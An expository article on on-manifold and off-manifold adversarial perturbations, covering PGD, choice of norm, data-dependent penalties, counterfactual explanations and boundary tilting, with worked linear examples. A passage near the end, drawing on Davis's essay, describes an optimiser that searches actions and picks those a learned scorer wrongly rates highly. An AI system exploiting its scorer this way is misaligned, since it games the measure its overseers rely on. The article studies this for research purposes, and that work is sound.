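# On-manifold and off-manifold adversarial perturbations

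## What the data manifold is, and what it means to leave it

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a classifier's input, usually a small one, chosen to make the classifier answer wrongly even though the right answer has not changed. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a photograph of a panda to GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. When they shifted the pixel values up or down by 0.007, GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence (the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks* reprints the figures). People see no difference between the two pictures. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the shift is too small for an ordinary 8-bit PNG file to store.

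Two groups found the effect independently in 2013. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered a range of correctly classified photographs so that a network labelled them "ostrich", in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013, reposted 2017) got malicious PDF files past malware detectors, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. Nobody has eliminated the effect since, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still describes neural networks as nowhere near as robust as human vision.

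One family of explanations is geometric. Photographs fill only a thin region of the space of possible pixel grids, called the data manifold, and a classifier learns from examples inside that region. A change to a picture is on-manifold if the result is another plausible picture within the region, and off-manifold if the result lies outside it. The panda's perturbation looks like faint static, which suggests that it is off-manifold, but testing this requires more precise definitions.

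### How a search finds a perturbation

A classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. Each image is therefore a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the classifier is a function f from points in that space to labels. The loss L(x, y) is a number that is large when the network gives the true label y little probability at the input x.

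The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is another list of 3,072 numbers, each the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value rises. Training adjusts the network's weights, but an attack keeps them fixed and changes the pixel values instead.

To call a change small, we need a norm, which measures its size. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The two norms can rank changes differently. With values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual L-infinity limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by that much gives an L2 norm of about 1.7. Switching a single colour value from fully off to fully on gives a larger L-infinity norm, 1, but a smaller L2 norm, also 1.

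The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. It runs in a loop:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
2. Take a short step that raises the loss. Under an L-infinity limit this means adding a fixed amount α to every value whose gradient is positive and subtracting α where it is negative.
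3. If the picture is now outside the size limit ε, pull it back to the nearest point inside. Under L-infinity this just trims each value's change to at most ε.

In symbols, x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL)), where Π pulls the result back within ε of the original input. The method is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. A few dozen rounds are typical, but the panda example used only one, with a step of the full size ε.

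The only constraint in this loop is the size limit, so nothing checks whether the picture still resembles a photograph. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) call an example found under a size limit alone a regular adversarial example. Biggio et al. (2013) had already noticed that following the gradient can lead into regions where real data have almost no probability. They worried that attacks would be unreliable there because training does little to constrain the classifier, so they added a term to the search that rewards closeness to known legitimate examples. Most later attacks on image classifiers omitted such a term, and a size limit alone tends to favour off-manifold changes, since these are usually the smallest changes that flip the label.

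### The manifold hypothesis

*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) uses a set of 698 greyscale pictures of a sculpted face as a test case. Each picture has 64 by 64 pixels, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The pictures differ in only three variables, two for the position of the camera and one for the lighting. A small change in any of these variables moves the point a little, so the pictures lie on a curved three-dimensional surface inside the larger space. This surface is the data manifold, and its intrinsic dimension is three.

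The manifold hypothesis is that this also holds for real data in general, so that photographs, too, lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixel values. The usual argument is that small changes in brightness or viewpoint connect each photograph to many others like it, while randomly drawn pixels almost never form a picture of anything. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) repeats these arguments but also calls the hypothesis controversial.

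At any point on a manifold, the tangent directions are the ones along which a very short step stays on the surface. The normal directions are at right angles to all of them. A k-dimensional manifold in n-dimensional space has k independent tangent directions and n − k independent normal directions, and n − k is called its codimension. A sheet of paper hanging in a room has two tangent directions and one normal direction. For the sculpted face, moving the lamp slightly is a tangent change, and adding a speckle that no lamp or camera position could produce is mostly a normal one. With an intrinsic dimension of about 20, CIFAR-10 has a codimension of about 3,050.

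Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, explain adversarial examples mainly in terms of codimension. They give each class its own manifold and surround the data with a tube of radius ε. The manifold has fewer dimensions than the space around it, but the tube has the full dimension of that space. A classifier can therefore be right everywhere on the manifold and still be wrong in much of the tube, where it has had no training examples.

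The figure of 20 is an estimate. On a surface of k dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows roughly as r to the power k, so Pope and colleagues estimated k from the distances between images and their nearest neighbours. For CIFAR-10 they got 13, 21, 25 and 26 using 3, 5, 10 and 20 neighbours respectively. For ImageNet, a much larger collection with 150,528 values per image, they got between 26 and 43. To check the method, they applied it to images from a generator with only ten inputs allowed to vary, and the estimate was near ten. Salvatore and colleagues used a related method on single CIFAR-10 classes and estimated about 20.

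There are decent reasons to think these numbers are too low. Salvatore and colleagues themselves note that methods based on nearest neighbours underestimate the dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with it. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) tested several methods on image sets of known dimension and found that the one Pope and colleagues used consistently gives low estimates. Its own method uses a diffusion model, a generator that learns in which direction a noisy image becomes more probable, and estimates the dimension from those directions. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Pope and colleagues estimated 7 to 13, while *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) gives diffusion-based estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. Even for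 the sculpted face, where the accepted answer is three, the eight estimators in the 2025 survey give values from 3.5 to 25.7.

Estimates also differ from class to class, so *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) treats image data as several manifolds of different dimensions instead of one. "About 20" is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, and possibly not even that. But even a dimension of 152 out of 784 still leaves about four fifths of the directions normal to the manifold.

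### What a random direction would do

With that many normal directions, almost any change leaves the manifold. If a random vector has n independent entries and we rotate the axes so that the first k run along the tangent plane, each axis carries the same share of the squared length on average, because no axis is special. The tangent part therefore holds about k/n of the squared length, so its length is about √(k/n) of the whole. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) derives this baseline for comparison with its measurements. For CIFAR-10 with k = 20, the ratio is √(20/3072), or 8%, so a random direction makes an angle of about 85 degrees with the tangent plane.

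A finding that adversarial perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the data manifold proves little by itself, because static is nearly perpendicular too. An on-manifold share clearly below √(k/n) would be evidence that a search is biased toward leaving the manifold. This baseline depends on k, which is uncertain. Shamir and colleagues estimated the CIFAR-10 manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a short code and decodes it again. Their code had 128 numbers, and setting k = 128 raises the baseline from 8% to 20%. A measured share of 12% would then count as a bias toward leaving the manifold, whereas against the 8% baseline it would count as a mild bias toward staying on it.

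Leaving the manifold is also not enough to fool a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. By the calculation above, most of that random noise points off the manifold, so if off-manifold changes cause the adversarial errors, they must lie in particular normal directions.

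### What is supposed to stay unchanged

An adversarial perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged. "Unchanged" can mean at least three things here, and the evidence for each comes from different sources.

One claim is that changing the pixel values in an image file does not change the real panda that was photographed. This is true but trivial, since it would still be true if someone replaced the whole file with a photograph of a gibbon.

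A more useful claim is that people would give the perturbed image the same label as the original. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a paper on medical scans, writes this as h(x) = h(x_adv), where h is the judgement of a human observer and x_adv is the perturbed image. The claim has to be tested by experiment, and a limit on the norm of the perturbation is only a proxy for it. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that the allowed set of changes should capture perceptual similarity and leaving better notions of similarity to future work. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) argues that the limits now conventional are well past the point where changes are imperceptible. But a visible change need not alter the label. Goodfellow and colleagues shifted MNIST pixels by a quarter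 of the range from black to white, and people could still read the digits easily.

The remaining claim is about what the model's internal variables encode. A network computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, between the pixels and the label. These can encode properties of the input, called features, such as fur or a round ear. When a perturbation flips the label, something near the output must have changed, but the picture doesn't show how much else did. The perturbation might leave the encoding of fur and ears intact and change only the last step, or it might make the activations encode the features of a gibbon.

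In ordinary cases, one of these claims can be true while another is false. If someone writing a 5 accidentally closes the lower curve, most readers will call the digit a 6, although the writer meant a 5. A network's activations may encode the closed loop whatever label the network outputs.

### When an example counts as on-manifold

For changes that stay on the manifold, a size limit does not protect the label. Slide along the surface of handwritten digits from the 5s towards the 6s, and at some point a classifier that answers "6" is simply correct. Stutz and colleagues therefore build the label into their definition. Let p be the distribution that real labelled images come from, and let x̃ be a perturbed version of an image x with label y. Then x̃ is an on-manifold adversarial example if

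f(x̃) ≠ y, while p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

That is, the classifier is wrong even though the original label is still the most probable one. For images that people have labelled, this is close to the claim about human judgement, but it implies nothing about activations.

The condition is difficult to check because it depends on p, the true probabilities, which nobody knows for real images. A dataset typically has one label for each image and none for the new image an attack produces, so we cannot look up whether a half-closed 5 is 60% or 40% likely to be a 5. A trained classifier's probabilities cannot be used instead, because its errors are what is being tested. Off the manifold, the condition does not make sense, because real images have zero probability there and a label's probability given an impossible image is undefined.

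Stutz and colleagues get around this by training a separate image generator for each class and searching over its input codes. Anything the generator for 5s produces counts as a 5. This method is only as good as the generator, and they concede that some of its outputs are not strictly on the true manifold. The problem disappears only when researchers make the images themselves using a known procedure, as Stutz and colleagues also did.

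The word "on-manifold" has a second use. Stutz and colleagues apply it to a perturbed picture that lies on the surface. Shamir and colleagues also apply it to part of the perturbation. They project the change d that PGD found onto the tangent plane at x and call the result its on-manifold projection. Adding that projection to x would give a point on the surface if the manifold were flat, but on a curved manifold a tangent step of length s ends up off the surface by roughly s²/(2R), where R is the radius of curvature. This gap is negligible for a tiny step, but on-manifold attacks usually need larger steps. *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (2023) closes the gap by stepping along the tangent plane and then returning the point to the estimated surface.

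There is another difference besides curvature. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022) computes "in-manifold" perturbations for its toy datasets in two ways. One is a grid search over the manifold, within the size limit, which finds the point with the highest loss up to the fineness of the grid. The other runs ordinary PGD through the whole space and projects the result back onto the manifold. Because PGD's search isn't restricted to the manifold, the classifier may well get the projected point right.

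## How a penalty on size decides which change is found

One common way to keep a perturbation small is to limit its size, as PGD does with ε. The other, which is older, is to include a penalty on size in the quantity that the search minimises. Both methods find much the same perturbations, and how they measure size largely determines whether those perturbations leave the data manifold.

### A price on size and a limit on size

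Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest change δ that makes a network give a picture x some chosen wrong label l. Solving that directly is hard, so they looked for the δ that minimises

c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l)

while keeping every pixel value in its valid range. The loss here is small when the network gives the wrong label a high probability, and c is the price per unit of size. If c is very large, the best choice is to change nothing. If c is very small, size costs almost nothing and the change can be long. They therefore ran the search for a series of values of c. The most useful value is the largest one at which the label still flips, since it gives the smallest successful change. (The paper asks for the minimum c, which looks like a slip, because c multiplies the norm.)

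*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) restates the problem with the squared L2 distance, which makes the algebra easier. At the minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero, so 2cδ = −∇loss(x + δ, l). The change δ therefore points opposite to the gradient of the loss at the perturbed picture, and its length is that gradient's length divided by 2c.

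Limiting the size of δ instead of penalising it leads to the same condition. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) allows δ any L2 norm up to ε and uses a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for turning a limit into a penalty. When the loss is locally convex (curved like a bowl), the best δ has norm exactly ε and again lies along the gradient at the perturbed picture. Any solution of the penalised problem also solves the constrained one, with ε set to the length of the solution. The reverse holds for convex losses. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so some values of ε have no matching c, which is why Szegedy and colleagues describe their results as approximations.

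*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) treats all such searches as one trade-off between loss and size. Some attacks fix the size and look for the worst error within it, and others fix the error and look for the smallest change that causes it. Biggio and colleagues preferred to fix the size, because a defender can block an attack that barely crosses the decision boundary by moving the threshold slightly. Someone who wants to know how far away the boundary is will look for the smallest change instead. The result is an upper bound on the true minimum, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out, because a better search might find a smaller change. For each image, Cinà and colleagues took the smallest distance found by any of 102 attack implementations as the best available estimate.

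Researchers include the penalty to keep the object recognisable. Because the penalty grows with the length of the change, it also favours the directions that move the score most per unit of length. Neither formula requires these to be the directions in which real data vary.

### A classifier with one meaningful input

A linear classifier is enough to show this, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that linear classifiers have adversarial examples too. The one used here has 100 inputs. In the data, the first input is either +1 or −1, and its sign is the correct label. The other 99 inputs are always 0. The data manifold is the line along which the first input varies, and its codimension is 99.

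The classifier's score is a weighted sum of the inputs, with a weight of 1 on the first and 0.3 on each of the others, and it answers "positive" if the score is above zero. It gets every real example right because the other inputs are zero in those examples, so their weights have no effect. For the same reason, training can leave those weights in place. The positive example has a score of 1, and the task is to find the smallest change that lowers the score to zero.

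| Search | Change to first input | Change to each other input | L2 norm | Share of score change from first input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input only (on-manifold) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Other 99 only (off-manifold) | 0 | −0.034 | 0.335 | 0% |
| All inputs, smallest L2 norm | −0.101 | −0.030 | 0.318 | 10% |
| All inputs, smallest L-infinity norm | −0.033 | −0.033 | 0.326 | 3% |

Changing the score by a given amount takes about three times as much L2 length on the manifold as off it. Each unused input has little effect alone, but moving all 99 together changes the score by 0.3 × √99, or about 3, per unit of length, while moving the first input changes it by 1. The best unrestricted change subtracts a multiple of the weights w, giving δ = −w/‖w‖² here. This leaves the first input at 0.9, so the correct answer is still clearly "positive".

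The on-manifold change isn't an adversarial perturbation at all. It brings the first input to zero, which is exactly where the correct label changes.

Under an L-infinity limit the contrast is greater. *Adversarial flows* (2024) proves that the best change to a linear score then moves every input by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. The score falls by the sum of the weights' absolute values, 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, for each unit of change per input, so a change of 0.033 per input is enough. Changing the first input alone would take a change of 1. The change needed gets smaller as the number of inputs grows. With 3,072 inputs, as in CIFAR-10, and the same weights, an L2 norm of 0.06 would be enough.

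The example also shows a weakness in the random-direction baseline. With one tangent direction out of 100, a random vector has about 10% of its length on the manifold. The smallest L2 perturbation has 32%, so by this baseline it favours the manifold, yet 90% of its effect on the score comes from inputs that carry no information. The first weight is larger than any other, which raises the on-manifold share of length, but the other 99 together contribute more to the change in score. The on-manifold share of a perturbation's length therefore doesn't determine the on-manifold share of its effect.

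The L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, reverses the outcome. Spreading a change over many inputs no longer makes it smaller, so the smallest change that works alters only the input with the largest weight. Here that is the first input, so the search stays on the manifold. Biggio and colleagues saw the same concentration when they attacked a linear malware detector under an L1 limit. Their search raised the count of one PDF keyword, usually "/Linearized", to its maximum before moving on to the next. Five to ten added keywords were almost always enough.

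L1 works so well in the 100-input case partly because the manifold happens to run along one of the axes. If we rotated the data so that the meaningful direction ran equally through all 100 inputs, changing any single input would move the data mostly off the manifold, with only 10% of the change's length along it. Images are closer to the rotated case, because no single pixel determines whether a picture shows a panda.

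### A stronger penalty shortens the change without turning it

One might hope that a heavier penalty would push the search back towards the manifold. For a linear score and an L2 penalty it doesn't. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, solve the problem of minimising (f(x + δ) − s)² + λ‖δ‖², where f is the linear score, s is the target score and λ is the strength of the penalty. Their solution is

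δ = m(wwᵀ + λI)⁻¹w, with m = s − f(x).

The change δ lies along w for every λ. Multiplying w by the matrix wwᵀ + λI scales it by ‖w‖² + λ, so multiplying w by the inverse divides it by the same factor, and the formula reduces to δ = m·w/(‖w‖² + λ).

In the 100-input case, with a target score of zero, λ = 0.1 gives a change of length 0.314 and brings the score to 0.01. Raising λ to 10 shortens the change to 0.158, and raising it to 100 shortens it to 0.029, so neither of these changes reaches the boundary. In all three cases, the first input moves about 3.3 times as far as each of the others and supplies the same 10% of the effect.

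A network's score is curved, so its gradient varies with the input, and a larger change may point in a different direction from a small one. Over distances short enough for the score to be nearly linear, though, the strength of an L2 penalty mostly controls the size of the change. To get a different direction, we have to change how the penalty measures size.

### Penalties that depend on the data

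One way is to make a step expensive in directions where real data hardly vary. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the data, which records how much each input varies and which inputs vary together. Replacing ‖δ‖² with δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, the squared Mahalanobis distance, divides the change in each direction by the data's typical spread in that direction. The smallest change that brings a linear score to zero is then

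δ = −f(x)·Σw/(wᵀΣw).

Each of the classifier's weights now affects the change in proportion to the variance of its input. In the 100-input case, Σ has no inverse because the unused inputs have no variance, so we can add a little noise to them, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best change then moves the first input by −0.999 and each of the others by −0.00003. This change is almost entirely on the manifold, and the search ends at a point where the correct answer really is in doubt.

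This depends on the noise being small. The first input accounts for 92% of the change in score when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but only half when the standard deviation is 0.33. The penalty relies on small variances, which are hard to estimate from limited data.

*Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (Williams, Katakkar and colleagues, 2024) derives this distance from a probabilistic argument. An ordinary L2 penalty amounts to assuming that the altered input comes from a distribution centred on the original that spreads equally in all directions, whatever the data look like. The paper instead assumes that the original and altered inputs are correlated draws from the same Gaussian distribution, with a parameter α setting the correlation. At α = 1 the search measures distance from the original input, and smaller values move the reference point towards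 the average of the data.

They tried it on a network that classifies Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. To turn a bag into a T-shirt, a search with an L2 penalty added a noisy outline of sleeves, while the covariance-weighted search added clear ones. The network gave both results 99% confidence. The covariance matrix had no inverse, as in the 100-input case, so they had to add noise to the transformed pixels before they could use the matrix.

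Biggio and colleagues added a term to their search that penalises low density directly. They tested it, with a weight λ, on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. With λ = 0, the search turned a 3 into an image that the classifier called a 7 but that only weakly resembled one. With λ = 10, the score changed more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7, which made it a more plausible picture but less obviously still a 3.

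The strictest method, used by Stutz and colleagues, searches over a generator's codes. Let G be the generator, a decoder that turns short codes into inputs, and let z be the code of the original input. The search looks for the smallest change δ to z that makes the classifier label G(z + δ) differently from the original. If the generator produces only plausible inputs, this method rules out off-manifold changes, which a covariance penalty only discourages. In the 100-input case, a perfect generator would have one code number that sets the first input, so the search could change only that input.

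Distance in a generator's code need not match distance in the input, because a small step can cause a large visible change from one starting code and almost none from another. If the generator is L-Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches distances by at most a factor of L, then a code change of size r moves the input by at most Lr. Pawelczyk and colleagues use this to show that two latent-space searches from the same starting code, with final radii r₁ and r₂, produce inputs at most L(r₁ + r₂) apart, a bound that is loose if L is large.

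Williams and colleagues compared the three kinds of penalty on tabular data. For each altered record, they found its five nearest neighbours in the real data and counted how many had the target label. On Adult, a census table used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year, the share was 6% with a plain L2 penalty, 12% with the covariance-weighted one and 100% with a latent-space search. The average L2 distances were 0.009, 0.018 and 0.206. On a table of rice measurements, the shares were 18%, 42% and 50%.

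The covariance penalty helped, but on Adult it left most of the altered records among neighbours with the wrong label. A single covariance matrix describes a data cloud shaped like a stretched ball, but real data may curve or form separate clusters. Comparing neighbours' labels is also an imperfect measure, because a record that has only just crossed the decision boundary will have neighbours of both labels even if it is perfectly realistic. Part of the latent-space search's advantage may therefore come from going further past the boundary. Generators aren't always faithful to the data either, and on Fashion-MNIST the latent-space search produced pictures that blended two kinds of clothing.

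### Counterfactual explanations

People also use the same search to explain decisions. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant who earns £30,000, and the bank tells her that she would have got the loan with £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, call this a counterfactual explanation, meaning a small change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. It is useful to the applicant even if she doesn't understand the model. To find one, the bank minimises the distance from her record plus a term for missing the desired score. This is Szegedy and colleagues' objective with different names for its parts, and Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name".

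Wachter and colleagues give two reasons why a counterfactual looks like an explanation and an adversarial example looks like a malfunction. First, most attacks use a distance function that favors small changes to many variables, whereas a good explanation changes only a few. They suggest the L1 norm, with the change in each variable divided by that variable's median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that outliers hardly affect. Second, a counterfactual should describe a way things could have been, and adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. Wachter and colleagues consider this requirement at least as important as closeness.

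Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both. Against the first, they cite work by Su and colleagues, who changed the label of most images they tested by altering one pixel. No change could be sparser, yet it explains nothing. Against the second, they point out that adversarial images still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed, which makes it odd to call them impossible.

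The one-pixel result is a good argument against sparsity, but it doesn't show that the distance function is irrelevant. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually vary together, so making a single pixel differ from its surroundings is a small change in L1 distance but a large one in a covariance-weighted distance. The printed pictures show that an off-manifold image can exist and cause errors, but the manifold explanation depends on how likely such an image is to appear among the photographs the classifier was trained on, which the printed pictures don't establish.

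Sparsity and realism can also conflict, because if two variables usually rise together, a realistic change has to move both. On a dataset of home-equity loan applications, the covariance-weighted version of Wachter and colleagues' method raised the average number of unnecessarily changed variables from 1.8 to 6.9, though it lowered the number on the Adult dataset. People don't always prefer the realistic option. In 481 comparisons on an artificial lung-cancer dataset, Williams and colleagues found that participants preferred explanations from a method that makes small changes over explanations that were actual records from the data.

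Browne and Swift themselves argue that the inputs have to mean something. Most people would understand income as a reason for refusing a loan, but the redness of a pixel isn't a reason for calling a picture a building. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so in their view no choice of distance can supply the missing meaning. They suggest searching over a network's internal variables instead, if we can find out what those stand for. In their invented example, a hidden neuron responds to hubcaps, and the network classified a picture as a building because that neuron's activation was 0.32. At 0.87, it would have classified the picture as a car.

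Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees with all of them about the definition. He argues that the two can't be the same thing, because an adversarial example has to be misclassified and a counterfactual doesn't. Suppose a classifier is right about every input that has a correct label. It would have no adversarial examples, but we could still search for the nearest picture to a given 3 that it classifies as a 9. The search would find a picture of a 9, which would be a valid counterfactual.

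A smaller difference, he adds, is that a counterfactual should be the nearest alternative, while an attacker can accept any example that is close enough. A more distant counterfactual may include changes that had nothing to do with the decision. For example, if the explanation says that an applicant needed a higher income and a different gender, when a higher income alone would have been enough, it wrongly suggests that gender mattered.

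Freiesleben replies to Browne and Swift that attacks also exist on meaningful inputs. For example, a loan applicant might get approved by adding two pets to the form, if the bank's model responds to pets and nobody checks. Some methods also produce sensible counterfactuals for images without using higher-level concepts from inside the network.

Freiesleben's distinction seems right as a definition, and the 100-input case fits it. With an L2 penalty, the search ends at a point whose correct label is still positive, so the result is adversarial. With a covariance-weighted penalty, it ends where the correct label changes, so the result is a counterfactual but not adversarial. The distance function affects which one the search returns, and the correct label determines what we call it. However, the definition needs a correct label, and Freiesleben accepts that unrealistic inputs may not have one.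 For images well off the manifold, someone has to decide whether a person's judgement of the picture counts as the correct label.

For a linear score, Pawelczyk and colleagues bound the distance between Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual and the results of two standard attacks, Carlini and Wagner's and DeepFool. DeepFool repeatedly steps to the nearest boundary of a linear approximation. All of these methods change the input along w, so the changes can differ only in length. In the 100-input case with λ = 1 and a target score of zero, the counterfactual and the DeepFool example are 0.029 apart, about 9% of the distance to the boundary. The gap disappears as λ goes to zero.

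They also compared the methods on real tables, by correlating the rankings of the variables that each method changed most. For a neural network on COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants, the L2-based counterfactuals had a rank correlation of 0.93 with Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.97 with DeepFool, but 0.71 with an attack that searches a generator's latent space. Counterfactuals from a latent-space method had a correlation of 1.00 with the latent-space attack, but only 0.67 with Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.65 with DeepFool. The figures were similar on Adult. The methods group by how they measure distance, largely regardless of whether they were designed to explain or to deceive. The correlations across groups are still fairly high, but these tables have few variables compared with images, so the split could well be larger for images.

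### Searching without a limit

Without a size limit, the result no longer has to resemble the original. In the 100-input case, suppose the first input is 0, which gives no evidence for either class, and the other 99 are 1. The score is 29.7, while no real example scores above 1. The usual logistic function converts this score to a probability that equals 1 to about thirteen decimal places. Setting the first input to −1, as in a real negative example, only lowers the score to 28.7.

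Image classifiers behave in a similar way. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune reported in 2015 that deep networks gave high-confidence labels to images that people could not recognise. Browne and Swift count their paper among the early work on adversarial examples, though the term fits loosely because there may be no original object whose label should have stayed the same. Biggio and colleagues note that a classifier estimates how probable each label is for a given input without considering how probable the input is. Its confidence therefore need not fall as the input becomes less plausible.

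The model also affects what a longer search finds. Zack M. Davis's essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) describes a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained, which means they trained it on perturbed digits with the correct labels. Its accuracy stayed high until the L2 limit reached about 4, and by then the search was making changes that people could understand, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo trained photograph classifiers against perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 10 and then searched up to 30, where two typical photographs are about 130 apart. The changes they found also altered what people said they saw.

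The linear example suggests why. If the weights on the 99 unused inputs were 0.01 instead of 0.3, the first input would supply 99% of the best change even under a plain L2 penalty. The most efficient direction would then be the meaningful one, with the same search and penalty as before. Davis does not claim the problem is solved, since some of the altered digits still contain meaningless specks and models trained this way remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

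Davis is interested in this because some systems search for actions and choose the one that a learned scorer rates highest. Even if the scorer is right about almost every action that people would naturally think of, an optimiser that tries enormous numbers of unnatural ones is running an attack with no size limit, whether or not anyone intends it. It will tend to pick actions that score highly because the scorer is wrong about them.

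How bad this is depends on whether training can remove such errors. Davis quotes a 2018 exchange about this between two AI safety researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that functions learned by gradient descent would keep odd errors that a powerful search could find, and that no realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano guessed that classifying every perturbed image correctly takes only a larger model and more data than classifying most of them correctly, and that adversarial training would probably work given enough of both. Davis thinks, somewhat tentatively, that Gaziv and colleagues' result favours Christiano.

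A reader who commented on the essay was less convinced. Adversarial training assumes that everything within a set distance of a labelled example has the same label. An optimiser that searches all possible actions doesn't stay within any such distance, so people would have to judge the new cases. That would be slow and expensive, and the reader worried that people's judgements may have adversarial examples too.

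## What has been proved about classifiers trained on low-dimensional data

The 100-input example assumed that the classifier had sizeable weights on inputs that never vary in the data. Several theorems establish whether training produces such weights in simple classifiers, but most of them assume flat data or a small network, so it is unclear how much carries over to image classifiers.

### Boundary tilting

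Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many tiny changes add up to a large change in a linear score, so classifiers with more inputs should be easier to fool. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) replied that the score also grows with the number of inputs, so the change stays the same relative to the score. To test this, they enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200. The L2 perturbation needed to fool a linear classifier on 99% of the test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the width of the image. The changes were just as visible as before, which shows that more inputs alone don't make a classifier vulnerable.

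Their own explanation is the angle at which the boundary between two classes crosses the data surface. The boundary has to cross somewhere between the classes, but it can do so at any angle. If it crosses at a right angle, a picture has to move along the surface to reach it. If it lies almost flat against the surface, it may separate the same pictures equally well, but a short step off the surface is enough to cross it.

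Suppose the data vary with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another, and let θ be the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the first direction. For normally distributed data, Tanay and Griffin show that tilting the weight vector from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the classification of a fraction

(1/π)·[arctan(0.001·tan θ₂) − arctan(0.001·tan θ₁)]

of the data. Tilting from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the classifications. A data point one unit from the crossing has a distance of cos θ to the boundary, so the same tilt brings the boundary from 0.99 to 0.16 away. At 89 degrees the distance is 0.017, and the tilt has still changed only 1.8% of the classifications. If the data don't vary at all in the second direction, the boundary can come as close as we like without changing any.

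This proves that badly tilted boundaries exist, but not that training produces them. Tanay and Griffin therefore trained support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers fitted to leave the widest gap between two classes, on the 3s and 7s. With a strong penalty on large weights, the weight vector was about 4 degrees from the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. With a weak penalty it was about 83 degrees away, the perturbations looked like faint static, and the error on test digits was higher than with an intermediate penalty. Extreme tilting was therefore a form of overfitting in this experiment. They suggested, without proof, that the same might be true of deep networks. The penalty worked only on raw pixels. When they first rescaled the data to give every direction equal variance, the distance from a digit to its adversarial version fell to around 10⁻¹⁸.

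*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would leave only perturbations along the manifold.

The SVMs never tilted along directions in which the digits don't vary at all, although the theory allows unlimited tilting there. An SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of training examples, so if every example is zero in some direction, the weight vector is too.

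### The argument from codimension

A robust classifier has to be right throughout the tube of radius ε around the data manifold, but adversarial training teaches the right answer only inside a ball of radius ε around each training example. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that these balls cover at most a fraction

π^(k/2) · Γ((d−k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1) · ε^k·n / V

of the tube's volume. Here d is the number of inputs, k the dimension of the manifold, V its k-dimensional volume and n the number of examples. The function Γ extends the factorial to fractions.

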